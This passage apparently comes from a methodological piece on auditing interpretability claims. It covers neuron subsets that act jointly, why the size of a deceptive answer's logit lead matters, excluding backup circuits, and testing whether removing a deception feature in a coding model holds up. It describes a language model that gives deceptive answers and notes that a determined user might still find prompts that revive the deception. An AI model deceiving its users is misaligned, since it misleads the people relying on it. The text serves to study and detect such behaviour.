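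Changing either of these subsets was enough to lose the original answer, so the answer needed both, as with an AND gate. They are therefore not redundant in the way the two riflemen are. The size of the original answer's lead probably explains much of the pattern. Such pairs appeared in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger lead. (Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the data.) The neurons' effects were close to additive, so a small lead is easy to erase in several ways. An auditor should therefore report how large the deceptive answer's lead was before the intervention, because many features would pass the same test if that lead was small.

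Excluding other routes is the hardest part, because a search can miss a route that exists, and one such route refutes the claim. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a reasonable search. The study removed a circuit for telling living things from objects, then ran the same discovery method on what was left and found almost nothing in four models. It adds that a backup could still exist if it needed a different objective, different data or a much larger set of edges.

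For the coding model, the auditor could remove the feature, repeat the search for influential components, and look for prompts that bring the deception back. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts does, the rate of deception on prompts of that kind is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That may justify the fix for ordinary use, but a user who deliberately searches for a prompt that still causes deception might find one.
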